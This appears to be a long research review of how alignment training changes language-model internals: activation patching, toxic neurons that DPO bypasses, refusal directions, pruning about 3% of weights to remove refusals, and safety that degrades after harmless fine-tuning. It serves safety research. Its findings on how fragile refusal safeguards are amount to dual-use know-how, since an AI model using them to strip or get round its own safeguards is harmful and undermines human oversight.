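The usual evidence that preference tuning acts in the middle layers comes from activation patching. Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, compared the base version of Llama 3.2 with the instruction-tuned version. Each has about a billion weights in 16 layers. The test material was 80 pairs of answers from a dataset by the AI company Anthropic, in which people had marked one answer in each pair as better. For each pair, Chaudhury calculated how strongly a model favours the better answer, $y_w$, over the other, $y_l$:

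$$\Delta = \log p(y_w\mid x)-\log p(y_l\mid x)$$

Chaudhury ran the same text through both models and stored their activations after every layer. He or she then replaced the base model's state at one layer with the tuned model's state, let the remaining base layers run, and recalculated $\Delta$. A rise in $\Delta$ means the tuned model's state made the base model favour the better answer more strongly.

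Copying activations from the tuned model into the base model had the largest effect at layer 8 and a small effect near both ends of the network. Random noise and the base model's own activations had almost no effect. Copying from the base model into the tuned model changed little. When Chaudhury mixed in the tuned state gradually, $\Delta$ also rose gradually.

Chaudhury ran two further analyses to show how concentrated the effect is. One used LASSO, a form of regression that sets most coefficients to zero, to predict the gain from the distance between the two models' activations at each layer. Only layer 8 kept a nonzero coefficient. The other rebuilt the tuned state at layer 9 from its four strongest directions. Transplanting this simplified state had an average effect of 161.6, compared with 160.3 for the full state. Chaudhury concluded that alignment is localised in the middle layers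 and has low rank.

The paper doesn't support a conclusion that strong. The abstract describes the tuned model as preference-tuned, but the methods section describes the tuning as supervised fine-tuning. Either way, the comparison includes everything Meta did between the two releases, so it can't isolate the effect of preference tuning.

The low-rank result depends on how much of the variance in the activations the four directions explain, which the paper gives as about 15% in the text but 98.6% in the table. If the table is right, the simplified state was almost a complete copy, and one would expect it to work equally well. The directions were also derived from the tuned model's full activations, not from how those differ from the base model's, so they may mostly represent general properties of text.

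The LASSO coefficient for layer 8 is −0.18, so a larger difference between the models at that layer went with a smaller gain. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the difference produces the gain. Distances at neighbouring layers also tend to be correlated, and LASSO often keeps only one of a group of correlated measurements, so a single surviving coefficient is weak evidence that a single layer is responsible. Doubling a probability adds only 0.69 to its natural logarithm, so an average effect of 160 suggests that log probabilities were summed over whole answers, in which case a few long answers could dominate the average.

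Even with all of this corrected, the method couldn't show where training made the change. The state after layer 8 includes everything the tuned model's earlier layers added, so the effect of transplanting it can't be credited to layer 8 alone. After the last layer, only the conversion into token scores remains. If Chaudhury replaced the state at every position, a transplant there should give nearly the tuned model's own preferences. A small effect at that point would mean that the two models hardly differ on these pairs, and that the layer-8 hybrid favours the better answers more strongly than the tuned model does. The peak at layer 8 would then be a product of combining the two networks.

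Copying weights avoids this problem, because a weight matrix doesn't contain the outputs of earlier layers. The weight-patching experiments in the first section used this method and traced the change mostly to shallow layers.

### The same change made in either of two layers

A network with two layers is enough to show why these methods can disagree. Let its stream contain three numbers: $H$, which is 1 if a request is harmful and 0 otherwise, an intermediate signal $M$, and a refusal score $R$. Both $M$ and $R$ start at zero. Layer 1 adds $aH$ to $M$, and layer 2 adds $bM$ to $R$, so that

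$$M=aH,\qquad R=bM=abH$$

The model refuses if $R$ reaches 2. For a harmful request, the base model gets only halfway, and training can close the gap in either layer:

| Model | $a$ | $b$ | $M$ after layer 1 | $R$ after layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Layer 1 edited | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Layer 2 edited | 0.5 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |

The two edited models give the same output as each other on both harmful and harmless requests. A freezing experiment would show that changing either layer alone is enough. Subtracting the original weights from the edited ones would give a change of 0.5 for the layer 1 edit and 2 for the layer 2 edit, although the larger change has no greater effect on the output.

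Suppose we now copy activations from each edited model into the base model. The state after layer 2 produces a refusal whichever edited model it comes from, so swapping it can't tell us which layer changed. The state after layer 1 produces a refusal only if it comes from the model whose first layer changed. This second swap identifies the changed layer, but not every place where the behaviour can be switched. In the model with the edited second layer, halving $M$ brings $R$ back to 1 and stops the refusal, even though training never changed the layer that computes $M$.

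Real networks have many more layers, but a change to the stream spreads in a similar way. Abbes and colleagues use the standard approximation for residual networks. If the stream after layer $l$ changes by a small amount $\delta_l$, the final stream changes by about

$$\delta_L\approx\Big[\prod_{j=l+1}^{L}(I+J_j)\Big]\delta_l$$

The identity matrix $I$ passes the change on as it is, and $J_j$ describes how layer $j$ responds to it. The responses can amplify, redirect or cancel the change. A switch between refusal and compliance that becomes visible only in late layers, like the one in the next section, can therefore come from a much earlier edit.

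The example also suggests why training can fail at either end. If $a$ is zero, layer 2 never receives the signal, so no value of $b$ makes the model refuse. Changing layer 1 doesn't help either when $b$ is zero, because nothing later uses the signal. Middle layers receive signals that earlier layers have extracted, and several later layers can act on the result. This may be why they often do well, though none of these experiments tests the explanation. Early edits can also have side effects. If another part of layer 2 used $M$ for arithmetic, doubling $M$ would disturb that too, while changing $b$ would not. Something similar may have lowered the Qwen model's mathematics score when its only trained layer was at the very bottom.

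### Results across model families

Preference tuning doesn't need access to the whole network, and of the results here, this one has the best support across model families. A single new layer at the bottom came close to full fine-tuning on Arena-Hard in two Llama and two Qwen models, although one research group ran all of those experiments. A middle block did nearly as well as all layers on the DPO loss in both families, but its lead over other placements is less certain when people or language models judge the answers. In a Qwen model with 3 billion weights, adapters in every layer had a clearly lower loss than adapters in the middle third, but at 14 billion, Zhang and Dong found no clear difference between the two.

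Other evidence for the middle layers comes from different kinds of training or intervention. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that refusal training worked best in the middle layers of one Qwen model. *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences* (2026) steered models towards a user's preferences by adding a fixed vector to their activations. This worked best around layer 16 in two Qwen models and a Llama model, which have 28 to 36 layers. As the two-layer example shows, steering can work well in a layer whose weights training didn't change.

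Only results from Llama models directly support ranking the bottom layers above the top ones in preference tuning, and Zhang and Dong's Qwen results contradict that ranking. Many transformers show large updates near the top, but mainly in supervised fine-tuning, and the pattern is weak or absent in the largest models. The claim that alignment is localised around one middle layer is based on a single pair of models with a billion weights each.

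## Does alignment training erase old computations or redirect them?

A base model will often follow an insult with another and answer a question about how to commit fraud. After alignment training, it usually won't. Training may have destroyed the parts of the network that produced the old responses, or it may have left them working and changed what happens to their output. Knowing which layers changed doesn't tell us which of these happened.

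Suppose a harmful request produces two scores in a network, $C$ for complying and $R$ for refusing, and the higher one decides the answer. Training can then produce refusals in two ways:

| Network | $C$ | $R$ | Answer | Answer if $R$ later falls to 40% of its value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 0.5 | complies | complies |
| Old computation erased | 0 | 0.5 | refuses | refuses |
| Old computation outweighed | 1 | 2 | refuses | complies |

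The two aligned networks behave identically until something weakens the refusal score, but they should differ internally. If training erased the old computation, the weights behind it should have changed a lot, its intermediate signals should be gone, and the behaviour should return only if further training teaches it again. If training redirected the computation, those weights should be nearly unchanged, the signals should still be measurable, and a small disturbance might restore the old answers. A real network could also do some of both.

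### Toxic neurons that DPO left in place

An early attempt to distinguish the two came from Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*. They studied GPT-2 medium, an old base model with 355 million weights. Its MLPs have no gate, so their output is a simple sum over neurons:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i=\sigma(k_i\cdot x)$$

Each neuron compares the residual stream $x$ with its key vector $k_i$ to produce its activation $m_i$. The activation sets how much of the value vector $v_i$ the neuron adds to the stream.

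To find the neurons that promote toxic language, Lee and colleagues first trained a probe, a linear classifier, on activations from GPT-2's last layer. It separated toxic internet comments from harmless ones with 94% accuracy. The probe's weights form a direction in activation space, and the researchers picked out the 128 value vectors most similar in direction. They converted the closest of these into scores for words, and the top words were mostly obscenities and insults. Subtracting one of these vectors from the stream lowered the average toxicity of the model's continuations from 0.453 to 0.305, so the vectors affected what the model wrote.

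The team then ran DPO on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations, which lowered the toxicity score to 0.208. The toxic value vectors hardly changed. Every weight matrix in the tuned model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original (1 means the same direction), and so did the toxic neurons' keys and values. But those neurons were much less active on prompts that used to provoke toxic text.

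A neuron can stop activating when its input changes, even if its own weights stay the same. Take a neuron with the key $(2,1)$ and a stream of $(0.5,0.2)$. The match is $2\times0.5+1\times0.2=1.2$, so the neuron is active. If earlier layers add $(-0.5,-0.3)$ to the stream, the match becomes $-0.1$ and the neuron adds almost nothing. Lee and colleagues found a consistent shift of this kind, which they called an offset.

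The offset came from tiny changes in many earlier MLP neurons, and most of those changes pointed in the opposite direction to the offset. They could still produce it because GPT-2's activation function gives inactive neurons a small negative activation instead of zero. If a value vector shifts by $-0.002$ along some direction and its neuron's activation is $-0.05$, the neuron contributes $+0.0001$ along that direction. Ten thousand such neurons together contribute 1. DPO could therefore move the residual stream noticeably while barely changing any single weight.

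Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO had bypassed the model's ability to produce toxic text rather than removed it. The toxic neurons still worked: when they were reactivated in the tuned model, its toxicity score rose to 0.458, about the same as before tuning. Lee and colleagues suspected that DPO makes small changes across the network because its loss keeps the model close to a reference model. Earlier work that trained networks on synthetic tasks without this constraint had found changes concentrated in late layers. But the constraint may matter less than they thought, since removing the drift penalty in Mukherjee and colleagues' GRPO runs hardly affected how many weights changed.

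### Half the neurons push the other way

This account attributed DPO's effect mainly to a handful of toxic neurons. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), including the earlier paper's first author, Andrew Lee, tested that claim in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* on GPT-2 medium and three newer models. They ran each pre-DPO model with the activations of chosen neurons set to their post-DPO averages. If lower activations in the toxic neurons explained the improvement, changing only those neurons should have reproduced most of it.

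| Model | Toxicity before DPO | 256 most toxic neurons set to post-DPO activations | All neurons that became less toxic set to post-DPO activations | Toxicity after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.210 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.241 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.245 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.191 |

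The toxic neurons accounted for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 and only 2.5% in Gemma. To find the rest, Yang and colleagues measured how much each neuron adds along the toxicity direction:

$$\Delta_i = (m_i^{\text{before}}v_i^{\text{before}}-m_i^{\text{after}}v_i^{\text{after}})\cdot \hat w$$

Here $\hat w$ is the probe's direction, scaled to length 1. A positive $\Delta_i$ means the neuron pushes the stream less towards toxicity after DPO than before. Between 52 and 58% of all MLP neurons had a positive $\Delta_i$, and the others pushed more towards toxicity than before. The total effects of the two groups were large and mostly cancelled out, so the drop in toxicity was the small difference between them.

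Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons with a positive $\Delta_i$ into four groups, based on whether the value vector points towards toxicity (toxic) or away from it (anti-toxic) and whether the activation before DPO was positive or negative. Lee and colleagues had considered only the neurons with toxic value vectors and positive activations. DPO lowered the activations of neurons with toxic value vectors and raised those of neurons with anti-toxic ones. Each group held about a quarter of these neurons in Llama, but in GPT-2 half of them had anti-toxic value vectors and negative activations.

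Setting all four groups to their post-DPO activations reduced toxicity more than DPO did in two models and nearly as much in the other two. Two yes-or-no properties allow only four combinations, so the groups together contain every neuron that became less toxic, about 239,000 in Llama. Copying only the half of DPO's changes that made neurons less toxic was almost certain to lower toxicity, so the result is weaker confirmation than it seems. The groups describe how the effect is spread across neurons and needn't be four separate mechanisms.

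A further experiment provides better support because it didn't use the tuned model. Yang and colleagues changed the activations of 55% of the neurons by 1%, up or down depending on the direction of each neuron's value vector. This matched or beat DPO in all four models, though it somewhat worsened a measure of general language quality. So very small changes across a network can be enough to suppress toxic text, provided that their effects are in the same direction.

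The later work therefore overturns the claim about which neurons matter but supports the broader conclusion that DPO didn't erase the old ability. Nearly half of the neurons push harder towards toxicity after DPO. These findings all rely on a single direction to represent toxicity. When the researchers tried three directions in GPT-2, many neurons counted as toxic along one and anti-toxic along another, and the neat grouping no longer held.

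### Refusal as a direction

Refusal is a different kind of behaviour, because the model has to recognise a harmful request and then respond to it in a particular way. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that a single direction in the residual stream largely controls it in chat models. The usual way to find the direction is to subtract one average from another:

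$$r = \operatorname{mean}(h_{\text{harmful}})-\operatorname{mean}(h_{\text{harmless}})$$

where $h$ is the model's activation at a chosen layer and position in the prompt. Adding $r$ to the stream makes a model refuse even harmless requests, and a weaker signal along $r$ makes refusals less likely.

Base models already have this direction by some measures but not by others. Arditi and colleagues took the direction from each chat model and checked how closely the corresponding base model's activations lined up with it. The activations lined up well on harmful prompts and poorly on harmless ones, much as in the chat model. Arditi and colleagues inferred that the representation exists before alignment and that safety training puts it to a new use.

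Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, extracted a separate refusal direction from each version of Llama 3.1. The base model's direction had very little in common with those of the tuned models. They then added directions to the final instruction-tuned model's activations for 100 harmless requests. The model refused all of the requests with its own direction added, 98% with the direction from an intermediate version trained only on example answers, and 8% with the base model's direction. Du and colleagues conclude that alignment changes the refusal direction.

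The two findings are compatible. A base model's activations can differ along the chat model's refusal direction but differ even more along other directions, such as those for topic or style. The average difference in the base model would then point mostly along those other directions. Du and colleagues also chose the most effective layer and position separately for each model, and directions from different layers needn't resemble each other. Their base direction still made the base model refuse 59% of harmless requests and the intermediate version refuse 85%. Without any intervention, the base model refused 21% of harmful requests, perhaps because its training text contains similar replies.

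The base model therefore already seems to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, while much of the link from that distinction to a refusal comes from alignment training. This is close to literal redirection, but training may create parts of the link rather than just activate one that already existed.

The form of this link depends on how the model learned to refuse. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) trained base models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families in three ways: on example answers, on example answers preceded by reasoning about safety, and with ORPO, a preference method that needs no reference model. Each method produced a refusal direction that differed from the base model's and from those of the other methods. Training with written reasoning produced the most distinct direction in all three families. The ORPO runs used a different selection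 of prompts, so some of the difference between ORPO and the other methods may come from the data.

Nguyen and colleagues also swapped activations between harmful and harmless prompts. The effect on refusal peaked in late layers but was usually present from the first layer, which they take as evidence that models learn about harm in pretraining. The first layer is poor evidence for this because its activations still mostly identify the words of the prompt, so swapping them is close to swapping the prompts. A steering experiment is more informative. In Gemma models trained on reasoned answers, adding the refusal direction where the signal was strongest, around layers 22 to 26, cut successful jailbreaks by 18.8 percentage points. Adding it in the layers with the largest causal effects, which were mostly later, cut them by only 5.8 points. Models may therefore recognise harm and act on it partly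 in different layers.

Describing refusal as a single direction is also a simplification. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) points out that models refuse for different reasons and in different styles, yet steering along any of several refusal-related directions had much the same effect. The success of one direction therefore doesn't prove that the network contains only one refusal direction. Developers can also train a model to rely on several. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes three models trained this way. In each, four to six directions could separately push compliance with harmless requests below 80%, but only two or three could push it below 10%, so the backup directions were not all equally strong.

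### How much of the network refusal depends on

If alignment mostly adds a link to existing computations, refusal might depend on a fairly small part of the network. In *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024) estimated the size of that part in two Llama 2 chat models. They scored each weight's importance to refusals and, separately, to ordinary tasks, then looked for weights that mattered only to refusals.

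About 3% of the weights met this description. Counted by rank, the share was about 2.5%, or fewer than 100 of the 4,096 independent directions in each matrix. Without these parts, the models rarely refused, and their average accuracy on six general tests fell from 58% but stayed above 50%. Guessing would score about 37%, so the loss of general ability wasn't negligible.

The 3% leaves out many of the weights most important for refusals, because the method deliberately excludes weights that are also essential to ordinary language. Some overlap makes sense, since a model has to understand a request before it can refuse it. The overlap was smaller in the MLPs than in the attention matrices.

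Wei and colleagues also tested whether probes can find the parts of the network that refusals depend on. Probes on more than half of the attention heads could separate harmful instructions from harmless ones with over 95% accuracy, but the most accurate heads were a poor guide to what refusals depended on. Information about harm is apparently available almost everywhere in the network, but only some of it affects whether the model refuses. This is a reason for caution about treating a signal that a probe can still detect as evidence that the computation behind it survives.

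Freezing the safety-critical parts of the models did not preserve their safety during further training. Lee and colleagues had similarly found that a model could become less toxic while the weights of its toxic neurons barely changed. Unchanged weights don't guarantee unchanged behaviour, good or bad, because a part of the network can lose its influence when its input changes or when other parts outweigh it.

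### Training only the neurons that respond to harm

NeST, the method introduced in the first section, uses the localisation of safety constructively. Behrouzi and colleagues start from instruction-tuned models and use a probe to choose the MLP neurons they will train. Every neuron $i$ in a group $c(i)$ of similar neurons receives the same change to its input weights:

$$w_i' = w_i + u_{c(i)}$$

If a layer has 100 selected neurons with 4,096 input weights each, training them separately would take 409,600 parameters. Training them in three groups would take 12,288. After training, the changes merge into the original matrices.

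The training data contained direct harmful requests with refusals and ordinary requests with helpful answers, but no jailbreaks. Even so, 1,000 unseen jailbreak prompts had a success rate of only 1.1% after NeST, compared with 1.0% after full fine-tuning on the same data. Full fine-tuning trained 7.6 billion parameters on average, while NeST trained 0.4 million. With rank-1 LoRA, the success rate was 7.6%. The LoRA comparison may be uneven, because the reported adapters range from 0.5 million parameters in a 7-billion-weight model to 18.8 million in a 14-billion-weight model, a larger difference than model size would explain at a fixed rank.

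Behrouzi and colleagues then took ten published models that other developers had adapted from the same starting models, for purposes such as medicine, mathematics and Korean. The average jailbreak success rate in these adapted models was 53.8%. The researchers reused the neurons and groups they had found in the original models and retrained only the shared changes, which lowered the rate to 0.8%. Those neurons were evidently still useful after the adaptation.

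This fits the idea that alignment connects existing signals to a new response, although the same number of randomly chosen neurons might also work to some degree. NeST starts with models that can already refuse, so it strengthens a link that earlier training made.

### A refusal signal that survives and loses

*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) presents the most detailed case for redirection. Guo, Chen and colleagues studied why models refuse less after training on harmless material. They first gave Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models extra safety training until the models gave no unsafe answers to a set of harmful requests. They then trained the models on 100 ordinary instructions with ordinary answers. Afterward, 59.6% of answers to the harmful requests were unsafe in the Llama version that had learned from about 10,000 refusals. The figure was 67.0% for a version that had learned to refuse through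 DPO.

One existing explanation was that a few unusual examples pull directly against safety. But refusals also weakened sharply when Guo and colleagues chose examples that conflicted as little as possible with them. They looked instead at how sensitive refusals are to small changes in the weights. Their measure is Fisher information, which appeared earlier as a score for single weights. For a whole weight matrix it becomes

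$$\hat F=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i g_i^{\top}, \qquad g_i=\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x_i)$$

where $x_i$ is a harmful prompt, $y_i$ is a refusal, and $g_i$ is the direction in which changing the weights would make that refusal most quickly more probable. The eigenvalues $\lambda$ of this matrix say how sensitive the model is along different directions. If the weights move a small distance $\alpha$ along a direction with eigenvalue $\lambda$, the model's answers should shift by about $\tfrac12\lambda\alpha^2$, measured as KL divergence. With $\alpha=0.1$, the shift is 0.5 for an eigenvalue of 100 and only 0.005 for an eigenvalue of 1. Guo and colleagues call the largest eigenvalue the sharpness.

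Before the extra safety training, the strongest direction in each matrix accounted for 0.491 of the sensitivity for refusals and 0.271 for science questions, the study's stand-in for general ability, with both figures summed over the network. The gap was widest in the second-to-last layer, at 0.718 against 0.223. Guo and colleagues conclude that safety depends on fewer directions than general ability does, so a small change in the wrong direction can damage safety more.

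The difference may have a simpler cause. Refusals vary less than answers to science questions, and many begin with nearly the same words. Similar answers produce similar gradients, which concentrates the eigenvalues whatever the answers are about. A test with equally uniform answers about a harmless topic would show how much of the concentration is specific to safety.

The extra safety training lowered the sharpness for refusals about a hundredfold in most layers. Training on the 100 harmless examples then lowered it further in the middle layers but raised it 11.2-fold in the last layer's MLP down-projection matrix ($W_{\text{down}}$). In a parallel experiment with a model trained on science questions, the sharpness for those questions rose only 1.2-fold in the same matrix. Guo and colleagues see this matrix as the point of failure, where later training disturbs a narrow route from recognising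 harm to refusing it.

The increase might be a result of the failure rather than its cause. Fisher information averages over answers the model itself would give, but the estimate here uses a fixed set of refusals, so its size depends on how probable those refusals are. In the simplest case, the gradient for a word with probability $p$ is proportional to $1-p$. If $p$ drops from 0.99 to 0.90, the gradient grows tenfold and its square a hundredfold. A model that has become less likely to refuse will therefore tend to look sharper, and one that has just learned to refuse will look flatter. But this can't easily explain why sharpness kept falling in the middle layers, so the location of the increase may still be informative.

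### Reading the signal layer by layer

Activations provide more direct evidence that the signal survives. Guo and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts the stream after an intermediate layer into word scores as if that layer were the last. For each harmful prompt, they took the highest score among words that typically open a refusal and subtracted the highest score among words that typically open a compliant answer. In the safe model, this margin became positive towards the end of the network.

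In the model with the further training, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and went higher, so the margin never became positive. This matches the last row of the table at the start of this section, where the network still computes something that favours refusal but something else now outweighs it.

The researchers then copied the safe model's activations into the weakened model, one layer at a time, at the position where the answer begins. Copying later layers restored more of the margin, and copying the final layer's output restored 96.9% of it. They describe the final layer as the dominant cause of the change. But as in the two-layer network from the previous section, copying the last layer's output copies nearly the whole decision, wherever the change began. The weaker effects at earlier layers are more informative because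 they suggest that later layers overrode the restored signal, though those layers could also read from other positions in the prompt, which still held the weakened model's activations.

Ten safety examples brought unsafe answers back to 0% after the training on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after training on 5,000. Starting the answer with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" reduced unsafe answers from 59.6% to 2.1% in the version with the most safety training, and from 85.7% to 34.9% in a version trained on only 256 safety examples. Guo and colleagues argue that a fixed phrase adds no knowledge of safety, so that knowledge must still have been in the network.

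That argument lacks a comparison with a model that never had safety training. Such a model might respond to the same phrase, because an apology is usually followed by a refusal in ordinary text too, or it might learn to refuse from the same ten examples. General ability mostly held steady after recovery, but the tests were multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, which would hardly show whether a model had begun to refuse too much.

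A stronger argument for redirection is that harmful answers returned after training on harmless examples. A hundred ordinary instructions contain no information about how to answer harmful requests, so whatever the model used to answer them must have been in its weights throughout the safety training. However, this further training also weakened other abilities. In the Llama model with the most safety training, accuracy on MMLU, a broad four-choice knowledge test, fell from 63.1% to 47.2%, a loss of about two fifths of its lead over guessing. In the corresponding Qwen model, accuracy fell only from 73.7% to 68.7%, while unsafe answers rose to 67.5%, so Qwen is the clearer case of refusals failing while most other abilities remain.

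When the later training changed only a LoRA adapter, the model kept more of its refusals, but this protection weakened with more data. The same Llama model gave unsafe answers 11.0% of the time after LoRA training on 100 harmless examples and 31.2% after 5,000, compared with 59.6% and 67.6% after full fine-tuning.

### Honesty and goals

Toxicity and refusal are convenient to study because a few words are enough to identify them. Honesty is harder to detect, and researchers have mostly measured something narrower. Du and colleagues looked for a direction that separates true statements from false ones, using simple claims such as which country a city is in. This direction was nearly the same before and after alignment, unlike the refusal direction. A probe trained on the base model classified statements about cities from the instruction-tuned model's activations with 95.9% accuracy, slightly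 better than the 94.7% of a probe trained on the tuned model itself. Adding the base model's direction also changed the tuned model's true-or-false answers about as effectively as adding the tuned model's own direction.

Factual knowledge seems to survive alignment in a similar way. The positions and layers where copying activations changed a true-or-false verdict were almost identical in the base and tuned models, with correlations of 0.98 or higher in Llama. Copying activations from the base model into the tuned model nearly always worked, but the reverse often failed, so alignment had also added new representations.

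None of this measures whether a model is honest. A model can represent a statement as false and still assert it, so alignment could leave the truth direction unchanged while making the model more candid, less candid or neither. Researchers haven't yet agreed on a direction or set of neurons for goals that they could compare before and after training. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a review of 373 studies, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) treat the idea that safety training changes outputs without fully changing the underlying representations as a hypothesis about particular models and interventions, not as a settled explanation. The case for redirection is good for toxic text in four models and for refusal in several families of small and medium-sized models. A disposition to mislead in rare circumstances would have no characteristic first word for a logit lens to detect, so researchers would need another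 way to recognise it before they could test whether training had erased it.

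## Do LoRA and full fine-tuning reach the same result?

Much of the research on what alignment training does to a network uses LoRA, because it takes fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning. The findings may not hold for fully fine-tuned models if the two methods produce different results. Two models can score equally well on the task they were trained for and still differ in what they have forgotten, or in how they answer questions unrelated to the training data.

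### Learning less and forgetting less

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Biderman and colleagues trained Llama 2 models with 7 billion weights on code and mathematics, then measured forgetting with three tests of common sense and school science. After instruction tuning on code, a fully fine-tuned model averaged 0.414 on these tests and a rank-64 LoRA model averaged 0.509. In mathematics, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.559 for full fine-tuning and 0.567 for rank-256 LoRA. LoRA models with higher ranks forgot more than those with lower ranks.

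In a small network, LoRA forgot less than full fine-tuning even when both learned the new tasks equally well. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, trained RoBERTa on six classification tasks until the two methods reached equal accuracy, and measured forgetting as the rise in loss on a sample of RoBERTa's pretraining text. Learning less therefore doesn't explain why LoRA forgot less in this network, though it may explain the code and mathematics results, where low-rank adapters also learned less than full fine-tuning.

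### Intruder dimensions

To find out how the two solutions differed, Shuttleworth and colleagues compared weight matrices before and after training using singular value decomposition. As in TinyLoRA, this splits each matrix into channels of different strengths, each with its own input and output direction. They took the ten strongest channels of each tuned matrix and looked for a match among the original channels. If a tuned channel had no match, they called it an intruder dimension. The condition is

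$$\max_i\,\cos(y_j,x_i)<\varepsilon$$

where $y_j$ is the output direction of the tuned channel, $x_i$ stands for each original output direction in turn, and $\varepsilon$ is a threshold that they varied.

A new direction can be unlike every original direction, even though the originals together span the whole space, if it is an even mixture of them. In four dimensions, the direction $(0.5,0.5,0.5,0.5)$ has a cosine of 0.5 with each axis. In 4,096 dimensions, an even mixture has a cosine of only $1/\sqrt{4096}$, about 0.016, with each. Suppose a matrix multiplies four numbers by 5, 4, 3 and 2, and training adds a rank-1 update of strength 10 along the four-dimensional mixture. The strongest channel of the new matrix has a strength of about 13.6, and its cosine with any original direction is at most 0.58, so it counts as an intruder at a threshold of 0.6.

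Fully fine-tuned models had almost no intruders among their ten strongest channels, even at thresholds of 0.6 to 0.9, where a channel easily qualifies as an intruder. LoRA models had many. Full fine-tuning had slightly adjusted existing channels, while LoRA had added strong new ones. In Llama 2, LoRA produced intruders at ranks up to at least 256, but a model trained on mathematics at rank 2,048 had none and looked much like a fully fine-tuned one. Awofeso, Orvieto and Geiping report in *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank* that LoRA updates often have a stable rank much lower than their nominal rank. That may be why even fairly high-rank adapters produce a few dominant new directions.

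Runs with more intruders tended to forget more. The rank correlation was 0.971 across RoBERTa runs with different learning rates and training lengths, and 0.59 in Llama 2. Neither model showed a significant relationship between the number of intruders and accuracy on the new task. At high learning rates, LoRA produced so many intruders that it forgot more than full fine-tuning. The claim that LoRA forgets less therefore holds only for sensible settings. With the constant $\alpha$ fixed at 8, adapters of every rank had intruders and forgot more than adapters with $\alpha$ set to twice the rank, although both did equally well on the new task.

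Shuttleworth and colleagues then tested whether intruders cause the forgetting. They took the strongest intruder in each matrix, with strength $\sigma$, output direction $u$ and input direction $v$, and rescaled it:

$$W(\lambda)=W_0+\Delta W+(\lambda-1)\,\sigma\,uv^{\top}$$

Setting $\lambda$ to 1 leaves the tuned matrix as it is, and setting it to 0 removes the intruder. In a Llama 2 model trained on mathematics, reducing $\lambda$ to 0.3 undid a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy by 0.1%. In a RoBERTa model, $\lambda=0.7$ also undid a third of the forgetting, without lowering accuracy. Weakening an original channel of similar strength made forgetting worse.

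This is good evidence that intruders contribute to forgetting, but the control is weak. It weakened an original channel, which carries part of what the model learned in pretraining, so it was bound to do harm. Shrinking the rest of the update by an equal amount would show whether intruders are especially damaging or whether undoing any part of the training helps. Intruders explain differences between LoRA runs, but they can't explain why full fine-tuning usually forgets more than LoRA, since full fine-tuning produces hardly any intruders.

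LoRA lost its advantage when Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in succession, merging each adapter into the weights before the next task. Each task added new intruder dimensions. LoRA models of every rank lost earlier skills faster than the fully fine-tuned model, and the lowest ranks did worst. This matters for alignment because developers often tune a model in several rounds.

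### Which method moves the weights further?

Studies disagree about whether LoRA changes the weights less than full fine-tuning does. If it does, that alone might explain why it preserves old skills. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, found that full fine-tuning changed a network about seven times as much as LoRA, relative to the original size of the weights. (The book gives the overall changes as percentages and those of individual components as fractions, with nearly the same digits, so one of the units must be wrong, but this doesn't affect the ratio.) LoRA also left the token embeddings, the output layer and the normalisation layers unchanged, because they had no adapters. Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, found that in safety training LoRA made larger updates than full fine-tuning in most layers.

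| | Verma | Mou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Reinforcement learning on mathematics | Example refusals, or DPO on safe and unsafe answers |
| Model with LoRA | Qwen3, 32 billion weights, 100 steps | Qwen2.5, 7 billion; Llama 3.1, 8 billion |
| Model with full fine-tuning | Qwen3, 14 billion weights, 200 steps | The same two models |
| Learning rates | Not given in the comparison | 0.00001 for LoRA, 0.000001 for full fine-tuning |
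| Measure | Change divided by the original size of the weights | Frobenius norm of the change, by layer |
| Larger update | Full fine-tuning, about 7 times | LoRA, in most layers |

These results needn't conflict, because each depends on training settings as well as the method. Under Adam, how far a trained parameter moves depends mainly on the learning rate and the number of steps. The size of a LoRA update also scales with $\alpha/r$. Verma compared models of different sizes after different numbers of steps, so we can't attribute the factor of seven to LoRA alone.

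Mou and colleagues made the better comparison because they used the same models and mostly the same safety data for both methods. But their learning rate for LoRA was ten times the rate for full fine-tuning. They chose it because LoRA learned slowly at low rates, while full fine-tuning at high rates caused severe forgetting. Thinking Machines Lab also found that the best rates for the two methods differed by a factor of about ten, so the choice was reasonable. However, it means the larger LoRA updates reflect common practice rather than anything inherent in low-rank matrices.

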